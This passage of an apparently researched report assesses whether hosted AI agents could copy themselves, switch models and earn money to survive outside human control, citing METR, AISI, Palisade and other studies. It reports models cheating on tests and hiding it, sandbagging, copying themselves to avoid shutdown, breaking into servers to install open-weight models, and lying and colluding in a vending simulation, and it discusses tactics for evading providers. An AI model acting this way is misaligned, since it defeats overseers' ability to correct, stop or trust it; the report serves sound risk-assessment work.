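METR has used a different method to judge whether a model could replicate. It estimates the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then extrapolated from past growth on aggressive assumptions and got a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed that most ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours.

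METR considered even a time horizon of 20 hours too short for rogue replication. An agent with that horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length, whereas an agent hiding from the police and fraud teams has to carry out long, complicated operations reliably. METR had also seen agents do worse in messy settings than on benchmarks. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR judged rogue replication by OpenAI's models very unlikely over the following six months, unless progress broke sharply from the trend.

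That argument was reasonable, but it concerned agents that hold the resources to run independently of humans. A hosted agent needs less, at least until its provider notices it. The projection also depended on measuring the next models, which METR could no longer do with any confidence by the summer.

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR detected and counted cheating. METR considered none of these figures reliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting successful cheats had raised the estimate only from about 2 hours 40 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The lower estimate for Sol is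 within the range that METR had called safe in November, and the upper one is more than thirteen times the 20-hour limit of that range.

METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, but its recommendations to developers now focus on a broader assessment. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks for evidence about a company's internal incidents, whether its agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up its research. For agents that run on their provider's servers, these questions are more useful than whether a model can open a cloud account, which such an agent may never need.

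### How far to trust the scores

Simulated services probably make most of the tasks easier than real ones would. A simulated cloud company has no fraud department that reviews an account a week later, and a simulated donor loses nothing by handing over money. AISI describes its tasks as simplified versions of the real actions, and says that models would have to complete several in sequence without being detected. In its cyber tests from the same period, for example, the best models completed on average half of the individual tasks suited to an apprentice, but struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages.

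A simulation can also make a task harder by leaving out routes that exist in the real world. An agent that can't forge an identity document might buy a stolen account or persuade someone to open an account for it. AISI qualifies its conclusion about the financial system with the words "without human enablers", and such helpers are not hard to imagine. Real-world trials of agents that handle money test some of these possibilities better than a simulated bank can.

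Evaluators may also fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, uses less computing power per task than it could, and does not always build a scaffold suited to the task. On one set of cyber tasks, two weeks of work on the scaffold raised a leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached 25% success with about 13% of the text the ordinary one used. A rogue agent might not have AISI's engineers, but it could keep improving its scaffold for longer than two weeks.

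OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 before release to make it more helpful and less harmful. Kinniment and colleagues found in 2023 that the released version completed a few more of their tasks than an early version had. Ordinary product work can therefore improve the component skills unintentionally. In METR's 2025 evaluation, by contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an estimated time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, well below its result with METR's scaffold.

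Models that recognise a test are a more awkward problem, because this can raise or lower their scores. In the RepliBench runs, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Others skipped subtasks that seemed ethically dubious, or reported success without having done anything. All of these behaviours lower the score without showing that the model lacks the skill. METR edited out refusals in 2023, replacing "I cannot complete this task" with a promise to make a plan, but this method doesn't work when a refusal looks like an honest failure.

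AISI has looked for deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by running an automatic monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts from past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about an intent to do badly, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. That was fairly reassuring in 2025, but it is less so for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says can underperform on evaluations undetected when instructed to evade the monitors. This doesn't show that the model tends to do so unprompted, but a low score from such a model no longer rules out the skill being tested, even if its written reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

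Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* finds that Gemini models usually act more safely when they realise that a scenario is an evaluation, but sometimes misbehave because they conclude that the evaluators are testing their ability to deceive and that they should pass the test.

Cheating also complicates these tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in an AISI study of cybersecurity tests used shortcuts, workarounds or explicitly prohibited actions to find the hidden strings that marked success. Evaluators have to discard such runs when measuring whether a model can solve the problem as set, but they should keep them when assessing the risk from rogue agents. A model that gets the answer by breaking into a part of the test environment it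 was told to leave alone has shown a skill that a hosted agent could use against a cloud company or its own provider.

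## Experiments in copying the agent's files and switching to another model

RepliBench mainly covers agents that copy a model's weights when they replicate. A hosted agent can keep itself running in two other ways. It can copy its scaffold, memory and instructions to another computer and keep calling the same provider. This is easy and protects the agent if it loses its original machine, but the provider can still stop every copy. The agent can also run the copied files on a different model, either another company's or one with published weights. This protects it if it loses access to the original provider, but it is much less clear how much of the agent is preserved.

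### Copies that keep calling the same provider

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that appeared in November 2025, shows how little there is to copy. *Agents of Chaos*, a study run in February 2026, describes it as a framework that connects language models to lasting memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. A timer can wake an OpenClaw agent at intervals whether or not anyone is using it. A folder of text files distinguishes one agent from another. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the agent starts every session by reading SOUL.md, which sets out its personality, values and communication style. Other files hold its operating rules, its memory and what it knows about its user. Changing a single setting switches the agent to another model.

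*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, argues that such agents could spread long before any model can steal its own weights. The files that define an agent total about 50 kilobytes. Even with the agent's history and to-do lists, they would be around a millionth the size of a large model's weights and take about a second to upload.

In the essay's example, a user named Alice tells her agent to make a copy of itself on a cloud service. While she sleeps, the agent rents a server through her account, downloads OpenClaw, copies its own files to the server and starts the second agent. Alice asked for this, so no harm is done. The essay's concern is copies that run where nobody is watching, commit fraud, or make more copies.

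According to the essay, the technical steps are well within the reach of early 2026 models, and this is hard to dispute. Bau Lab was already using a tool that starts an OpenClaw agent on a rented machine with a single command. Money is a bigger obstacle. Some hosting is free, and an owner may have left the agent a card number or a browser logged in to a payment account, but a copy will eventually need an income to keep running.

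*SOCK*, the small benchmark from 2025, is the closest thing to a laboratory test of this kind of copying, because its agents copy program files and not weights. Its five tasks are to duplicate the agent's code in the same folder, start a new process, leave a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy the code into a neighbouring container (a sealed-off compartment that behaves like a separate computer). Eight models tried each task once, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. The benchmark's overall score is less useful than the pass counts because it also rewards speed and low resource use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed two tasks, got the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five. The tasks end once the copy or process is in place, so they do not test whether a copied agent could do any work.

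A team at Fudan University left hosted models out of its 2025 replication study because agents that use them depend on the provider. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* notes that if OpenAI shut down the server for its o1 model, an agent using o1 would stop, and so would any copy of it.

### How hard the copies would be to stop

Hosting companies, model providers and payment firms can each cut such a copy off, and *Personality Self-Replicators* adds that security researchers could exploit flaws in the agent's own software. The essay compares the likely harm to the scams, spam and wasted computing power caused by computer viruses, with a continuing burden on everyone who has to defend against them. It does not expect a catastrophe. Malware can be hard to eliminate, though. Police forces from eight countries seized the servers behind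 Emotet in 2021, and it was spreading again within a year.

A more speculative part of the argument is that the agents could evolve. Copies that are better at spreading leave more copies, and any edit to the text files counts as a mutation. Unlike a virus, an agent could also make such edits on purpose. A commenter expected the most successful agents to produce many poorly funded copies instead of a few rich ones. For example, an agent with enough money for 500 million tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, could give it all to one copy or give each of a hundred copies enough for 5 million. If it split the money and a thief emptied one wallet, ninety-nine copies would still be running. The same commenter argued that, as with antibiotic resistance, a measure that kills most of the copies and then stops will leave those best able to survive it.

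This could matter for a provider that is deciding whether to close suspicious accounts one by one or all at once. But selection needs many generations of copies, and each generation has to cover its own costs while relying on a model run by a company that would like to stop it. Until somebody observes a population that lasts that long, the evolutionary argument gives little reason to expect a first success, though it does suggest what could follow one.

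Other commenters doubted that the first success was close. One ran an OpenClaw agent for research and found it passive, often stopping to ask permission for things it had already been told to do. He or she thought that frontier models could keep themselves running but did not tend to, and that the risk would become serious when open-weight models reached the level of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time. The same commenter expected that in six to nine months, or late 2026. Another pointed out that agents still failed the tests websites use to keep out bots. A third argued that cryptocurrency payments are traceable, and that a large population of agents would leave a large trail.

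The essay's author replied that providers already handle tens of trillions of tokens a day, and that it isn't clear which features would identify a rogue agent. The author agreed that providers have a very powerful point of intervention as long as only a few companies sell models good enough for the job. At the time, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. One commenter put the chance that self-replicators of this kind would appear by the end of the year at 50%.

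According to a note added to the essay, RepliBench had already described the "API only" case in 2025. But a former member of the AISI team commented that he had not managed to get much about scaffold-only replication into the published benchmark. As a result, this form of copying, which needs the least skill, has been among the least tested.

### What OpenClaw and Moltbook add

Moltbook is a Reddit-like discussion forum where OpenClaw agents post and humans mostly watch. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum had more than 200,000 verified agents and that Meta had bought it. Agents there discussed the horror of losing their memories, and some proposed technical remedies.

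Such posts are hard to interpret because, as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, people faked some of them and prompted many others. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggested a sensible test: whether anything said on Moltbook changes what the agents do elsewhere. For example, agents that found a religion forbidding tool use on the Sabbath might stop using tools that day in their ordinary work, and agents that complain about their memory might write software that people then attach to them. Posting about survival takes little effort, but an agent that set up a spare server would provide evidence that it was trying to survive.

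Wilson and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live forum for a week, at about 400 sessions each. Four agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with different personality files (SOUL.md). The average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one told to explain things. Another four had identical files but different models, and their averages ranged from 96 words with GPT-5.4 to 216 with Claude Opus 4.7. The team concluded that the personality file had the strongest influence on behaviour.

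The design favoured that result. At every session the team told the personality agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but told the agents with different models only to engage with the platform. Each condition also had only one agent. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a small text file can give an agent a recognisable manner for a week among strangers. It measured post length, the use of questions and hedges, and choice of topics, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have kept up a project of its own.

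Copies may also diverge without any change of model. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit SOUL.md because earlier agents that could edit it had changed personality and, in some documented cases, become hostile. A rogue agent that kept its files fixed would avoid this, but it would also lose the ability to adapt that makes the evolutionary argument worrying.

### What survives a change of model

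*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* reports moving an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude with its name, memory, software version and task records intact. In a separate supervised trial, an agent went from Codex to another system, Muse, and back five times, completing its task on the first attempt each time. The paper claims only that the records carried over and the work resumed, not that the agent behaved the same afterwards. Its procedure also disables the old copy before starting the new one, so that two agents don't both act as the original. This safeguard depends on everyone cooperating. It wouldn't stop a rogue copy that had its own working passwords; somebody would have to revoke those passwords, or the provider would have to refuse to serve it.

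How much knowledge survives a switch to another model depends on how the agent wrote it down. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) gave two small open-weight models 48 invented histories to be questioned on. The answers were random codes, so neither model could know them from training. Each model turned the histories into stored memory, then answered questions using its own memory and the other model's.

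| Memory the model read | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes it wrote itself | 37.6% | 47.2% |
| Free-form notes the other model wrote | 47.5% | 33.9% |
| Fixed-format records it wrote itself | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed-format records the other model wrote | 84.5% | 98.8% |

Fixed-format records, which store each fact as a subject, a relation and a value, survived the swap almost perfectly. With free-form notes, the quality of the model that wrote them mattered most. Qwen left less out of its notes than Llama did, so Llama did better with Qwen's notes than with its own, and Qwen did worse with Llama's.

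A hosted agent preparing for a weaker successor would benefit from the direction of the switch, because the stronger model would write the notes and the weaker one would read them. But it would have to write good notes before the provider cut it off, since poor ones seem hard to repair later. When Goyal and Ray had models repair poor notes without the original history, none of the 48 cases got back to 90% of normal performance. Their two models were also about the same size, and their questions tested facts, such as a password would be, rather than harder-to-pass-on skills like using that password without attracting attention.

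Goals are harder to test. The closest experiment is in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which gave three open-weight models the same persona, a rule-abiding office assistant, and the same memory of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to cut corners. The models then had to decide whether to follow a company's rules under pressure to bend them. Gemma followed the rules 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM changed the rate by 3.3 points, and replacing it with DeepSeek changed it by 2.5. Both changes were larger than the team would expect from rerunning the same model, but the difference between DeepSeek and GLM was not.

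These shifts are small, and the 2.5-point one barely passes the statistical test. Comparing runs with and without the files is more informative. The persona and memory raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no detectable effect on the other two models. Every model promised strong compliance beforehand in every run, so asking an agent whether it still holds to its instructions would have revealed nothing. For the same reason, an agent choosing its own successor would have to watch what the new model did rather than ask it.

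All three models followed the rules in that experiment more than 90% of the time without the files. But most developers train their models to refuse instructions to hide from their provider. If the files contained such instructions, another company's hosted model might decline to continue, or report the request. Refusals are less of an obstacle with an open-weight model, because whoever runs it can remove them by further training.

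Whether an unwanted aim survives the switch also depends on where it came from. If it came from something in the agent's files, such as a badly worded task or a planted instruction, it moves with the files. An aim that came from the original model's training stays behind in the weights unless the agent has written it down. The successor might then have the rogue agent's money, accounts and notes but not use them for the same purpose.

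Personas seem to transfer best, at least in existing tests. *Persona self-replication experiment* (2026) took a text from Reddit that tells a model it has awakened and trained GPT-4o to favour that identity. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the resulting persona then specified 50 training conversations for two successors, one built on a fresh copy of GPT-4o and the other on Llama. When given pairs of answers to 50 questions, the original persona identified its own answer 58% of the time against the GPT-4o successor and 52% against the Llama successor, where guessing would give 50%.

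The persona's text accounted for most of the trained models' success in passing for the original. Ordinary GPT-4o, given the text but no extra training, did even better: the original mistook GPT-4o's answers for its own in 39 of 50 cases. When the trained models ran without the text, the original told their answers from its own almost every time.

Real users have found such moves less convincing. According to the same experiment's write-up, OpenAI suppressed the "awakened" personas by retraining its models, redirecting suspicious conversations and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat service. Some users tried to move their AI companions to other models, generally with poor results. The users may have been attached to more than a style of speech, or they may have lacked the fine-tuning that the experimenters had. *Nine Models, One Soul* (Hexx, 2026), self-published in the name of an agent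 on Claude Opus 4.6, describes giving that agent's files to nine models and asking whether they felt like the original. None answered yes. Such answers are weak evidence either way, given how little the promises in the compliance experiment revealed.

### When a hosted model installs an open-weight one

An agent that expects to lose its provider needs a working model on a machine the provider does not control. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade tested almost exactly this situation. They gave an agent one computer and set up a second that ran a deliberately vulnerable website. The agent had to break into the second computer, install a model and its scaffold there, and get the model to answer a query. Across the full set of experiments, the sites had four common types of vulnerability: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control.

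Open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not copy theirs, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model that Palisade had placed on the starting computer. The figures below are for the first website, and the success rates exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
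| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Success rates are much lower when refusals are counted. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of all its runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 7%. Excluding refusals is right for measuring what a determined agent could do, since a rogue agent is one that has not refused, but it would overstate how often these models would produce a working copy when asked.

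The Opus result matters most for hosted agents because the Qwen model would have kept answering even if Anthropic had cut off Opus 4.6 the moment the run ended. In a few runs, the agent worked out by itself that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first computer. Palisade saw this most often with Opus. An agent can therefore leave its operator's machine with only its small files and download a model after it arrives.

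The break-in is also the step that a hosted agent might be able to skip. If it has money or somebody's cloud account, it can rent a suitable server and only needs to install the model. Anthropic's models became much better at installation within a year. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 succeeded in six of 37 runs, and most of its failures came at the very end, when the installed model should have started to respond. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29.

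Palisade counted a run as a success as soon as the new model answered. It did not test whether the Qwen agent could take over work that Opus had begun, look after an account or stay online for a week. A later copy would also have only the weaker model's abilities. On the same website, Opus succeeded in 81% of attempts and the model it installed in 19%, so the chance of two successive copies with one try each would be about 0.81 × 0.19, or 15%. When copies that Qwen3.5-122B had already made tried to spread to new websites, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third.

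However, a copy that fails can try again, and a successful replication took only 30 to 60 minutes. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from one rented machine to three others in succession. It needed only a single prompt and no human help, and it took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The conditions were easy in several ways. Each site had one simple weakness and no defences such as a firewall or intrusion detection. The passwords that gave control of the machine were stored in places where real websites seldom keep them. Palisade also told the agent which computer to attack and what to do there, so the experiment tested its ability but not its inclination to do this. Every target had processors able to run the model, which few machines on the open internet have. An agent that rented a suitable machine would not have to get past defences or find a target with the right processors,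 but it would again face the problem of payment.

### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

The 2025 replication studies tested both whether models could copy themselves and whether they were inclined to, with mixed results. The Fudan team gave each of 32 systems ten chances to copy itself, weights included, onto a machine it could already reach, and 11 succeeded at least once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that the success rate rose with size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. So well over a year before Palisade's experiment, fairly small models could already copy themselves to a machine they didn't have to break into.

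The Fudan team also set up a scenario in which an agent working on something else discovered that a human planned to shut it down. In some trials the agent copied itself elsewhere before the shutdown, although nobody had told it to. That is closer to rogue behaviour, but the researchers had built the scenario around the threat, so we cannot infer from a few successes how often an ordinary agent would react this way.

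*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested how inclined 21 models were to replicate themselves without being told to, in a realistic business computing environment. It concluded that more than half showed a marked tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication under operational pressure. Palisade's paper cites this as evidence that many models attempt self-replication.

The load-balancing half of the experiment supports only a much weaker conclusion. An agent had to keep a busy online service responding within 50 milliseconds, and it "replicated" by using a standard command to run more instances of its own service. A human administrator would do the same, and the agent could complete the task only by expanding to at least three instances. The researchers measured risk by how often an agent started more instances than the job required. Qwen2.5-72B did so in all ten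 of its trials, creating 66 new instances in total, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 created 20 and never exceeded the requirement. Extra instances are wasteful and could be expensive, but they stay in the customer's own system, where the customer can see and delete them.

In a more relevant variation on the test, Zhang and colleagues told some of the agents not to use any of the system's resources, which conflicted with the instruction to keep the service fast. OpenAI's o4-mini then added instances in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped altogether. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been restrained in the main test, still added them in every trial. These agents had to break one instruction or the other, so it would be unfair to call them rogue. But the result suggests how a hosted agent might start making unauthorised copies if more computing power would help it finish a job and it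 treats the prohibition as less important than the job.

### How far a weaker model can carry on

The best evidence on what a substitute model can do alone comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experimental worm that runs on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. In 15 seven-day runs on a sealed network of 33 machines, with no human involved, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (62%). Its longest chain of copies was seven generations.

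Guan and colleagues acknowledge that models this small lose track of passwords they found earlier, repeat attacks that have already failed and write code with basic errors. The researchers compensated with a scaffold that broke the work into stages, stored discoveries and supplied technical information when the model needed it. They argue that small models reason well enough for the task and mainly lack knowledge. If they are right, the gap between a hosted frontier model and its substitute is smaller than comparing the models alone suggests, because a frontier agent could write the scaffold and collect the information while it still had access to the hosted model.

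Nobody has shown an agent doing that. In this experiment, people with security expertise designed the scaffold and told the worm to spread. They also seeded the machines with common weaknesses and built no concealment into the worm. A single network of 33 machines is also a much easier setting than the internet.

The worm is structured like a hosted agent. Most machines it infected could not run a model, so the copies on them sent their queries to infected machines that could. These copies were still scaffold-only, but their "provider" was a hijacked computer with no misuse classifier and no staff to close the account. To stop the worm, defenders would have to find every machine running the model.

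*Persona self-replication experiment* suggests that an agent could also use both kinds of model at once, doing its riskiest planning on an open-weight model elsewhere and sending only narrow technical questions to a stronger hosted one. It would still get much of the benefit of the frontier model, and the provider would see a customer asking for help with ordinary programming.

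## Trials of agents that earn and spend money

An agent that copies its files to a new machine and keeps calling a hosted model adds to somebody's bill. While the original operator pays, the agent lasts until the operator notices. After that it needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, treat an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs over the same period:

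E[*R*] ≥ *M* + *T* + *S* + *F* + *W*

Here *R* is revenue, and the costs are *M* for model usage, *T* for paid tools, *S* for servers and storage, *F* for transaction fees, and *W* for work wasted on failures and retries. The agent also has to cover losses such as refunds, bad purchases and stolen funds. The condition concerns averages, so the agent needs a reserve. An agent with enough money for three days stops after three days without income, even if it would have made a profit over the month.

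### The daily bill

Model usage is usually the largest cost because the scaffold resends the history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps a day, sending 50,000 tokens and getting 2,500 back at each step. It uses 20 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens a day. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5, which are $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that usage costs $100 + $25 = $125. With $5 for hosting, the agent must earn $130 a day, or about $47,000 a year, before any losses.

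The quantities are illustrative, and newer models have different prices. Providers also give a large discount, called prompt caching, on text they have recently processed. This helps an agent a lot, since most of what it sends at each step repeats the step before. The table applies the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* to the same day's work, with $5 for hosting. The last column assumes that 90% of the input gets the discount and ignores the small surcharge for storing text in the cache.

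| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Daily cost without caching | Daily cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $205 | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $130 | $49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $105 | $37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $55 | $23 |

In September, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the OpenAI model launched at $10 and $50. At those prices, the uncached bill would be $255. The $5 for hosting is a high estimate, because Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent, or less than $2 a day. So an agent that uses caching well and picks a mid-priced model might need $25–50 a day. It could need less if it ran only when it had paid work.

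### Agents that run real shops

Andon Labs, an AI safety company in San Francisco, tests agents by having them run real businesses. Its best-known trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. Anthropic later said that staff had goaded the agent, named Claudius, into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

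For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved Claudius to newer models and gave it web search, a customer database and better information about its stock. They also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the business became profitable, though The Decoder called the results of adding a chief executive mixed. The shop expanded to three locations. AllMind's *Project Vend* reports that at one point in the third quarter the business had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 target. Supporting itself would be harder for an agent than making a profit on snacks, because it would also have to pay for the model and the people who move the stock.

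A similar trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went badly. The agents started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, spent it on items including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger premises. Fortune (2026) reports that each business has a lead agent and subordinate agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, while people do the physical work. Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Mona started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had 18,486 kronor left after less than three months, a drop of 93.8%. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, gives a lower starting budget of just over $21,000, puts sales at more than $5,700 and attributes much of the spending to one-time set-up costs.

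Luna, the agent at the San Francisco shop Andon Market, received $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna was placing large, unnecessary orders and making mistakes with staff schedules less than two weeks after the shop opened. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

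The losses in these trials are useful mainly as evidence about the agents' commercial judgement, because a rogue agent would have little reason to open a café and take on its rent, wages and equipment. Claudius and Luna could carry out the individual tasks of running a shop, but they set bad prices, bought too much or gave in to pushy customers. The same mistakes would lose money in an online business too, though usually less.

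### The simulated vending machine

Agents do much better in Andon Labs' simulation of the same kind of business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, choosing stock, setting prices and negotiating by message with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The headline score is the average over five runs.

In the newest results, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 managed competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about $31 for each simulated day, well short of the $130 in the example above, but a vending machine doesn't need an agent that works all day. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*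 reports that a whole run uses 3,000–6,000 messages and 60–100 million output tokens, with at most 69,000 tokens of history at a time. At Opus 5's prices, the output would cost $1,500–2,500, and the input could cost about $2,100, even with no caching. If Opus 5 used a similar amount in the July test, the machine's earnings would have covered the cost of running the model and left more than $6,000.

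There are two reasons not to apply this result to a real business. First, the simulated shoppers buy according to a formula based on the price, day, season and weather, whereas Claudius lost money to customers who talked it into bad deals. Second, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, far more than the other models did, and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had started the collusion by proposing a minimum price, which it soon undercut. Price fixing is illegal in most countries, whether or not the companies keep to the deal, so some of Opus 5's record balance would have been illegal income.

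Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company had previously seen deception and power-seeking from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The company considered Opus 4.8 an improvement but judged Fable 5 a step back because it rationalized its misconduct. Cheating raised profits in the simulation, which had no police or fraud teams. A hosted rogue agent might also profit from cheating, but its suppliers could complain to the companies that hold its accounts.

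### Freelance work

Online freelancing suits a hosted agent better than shopkeeping because it needs no premises and the product is a file. The best measure of how well agents do such work is the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real assignments from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the main score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

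*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, on which the best agent then scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 (21.3%) or GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

These scores allow a rough calculation of profit, assuming a client pays $600 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. The $600 is the average value of a project, based on The Decoder's total of $144,000 for all the projects. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models it tested in July.

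| Model | Acceptable projects | Expected pay per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 | $150 (assumed) |

An agent that spends the full $150 cap on each attempt must succeed one time in four to break even. Fable 5's success rate was well below that and Fable 5.2's is well above it, so on these assumptions freelance work went from a loss to a profit within a few months of 2026. The calculation is crude, since most attempts probably cost less than the cap and the projects agents do well may pay less than average. Even so, the 2.5% figure that Qu and colleagues cited in April as a sign that agents could not support themselves is badly out of date.

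The index's main omission is the business side of freelancing. The agent gets a brief and the necessary files, so it never has to find a client, win the job against other bidders or collect the money. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that three such tests also use well-defined, self-contained tasks, so a high score wouldn't mean that agents could do a whole digital job.

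An agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. Its automated judge was also too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator. A client who opened both files would probably want a refund, and might leave a bad review that prevented the agent from getting its next job.

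The market for simple jobs is also shrinking. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of freelance platforms, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers had acknowledged that AI was cutting into contracts of $500 or less. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, but the average pay per contract fell by 13%. If an agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, its clients could get most of what it sells by using the model themselves, for the price of the tokens. The agent would do better with complicated jobs, but clients tend to want an expert with a track record for those.

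One agent's report on its finances suggests how much the business side of earning money matters. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife describes running on a budget of $30 a day, close to the cached cost of Opus 5.5 in the first table. Its only income came from a contract to build a bot in the second week, and covered about 2% of its costs. Two publishing platforms then closed its accounts without explanation, and a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids. These are the agent's own figures, and it may have been bad at selling and running on a weak model. But its troubles came from finding buyers and keeping its platform accounts, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't test.

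Publishing in bulk has brought in more, at least briefly. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week from a platform that pays writers, or roughly ten cents a post. That income, about $29 a day, would cover a cheap model with good caching, but it would depend on the platform continuing to pay for that many machine-written posts.

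### Gifts from people

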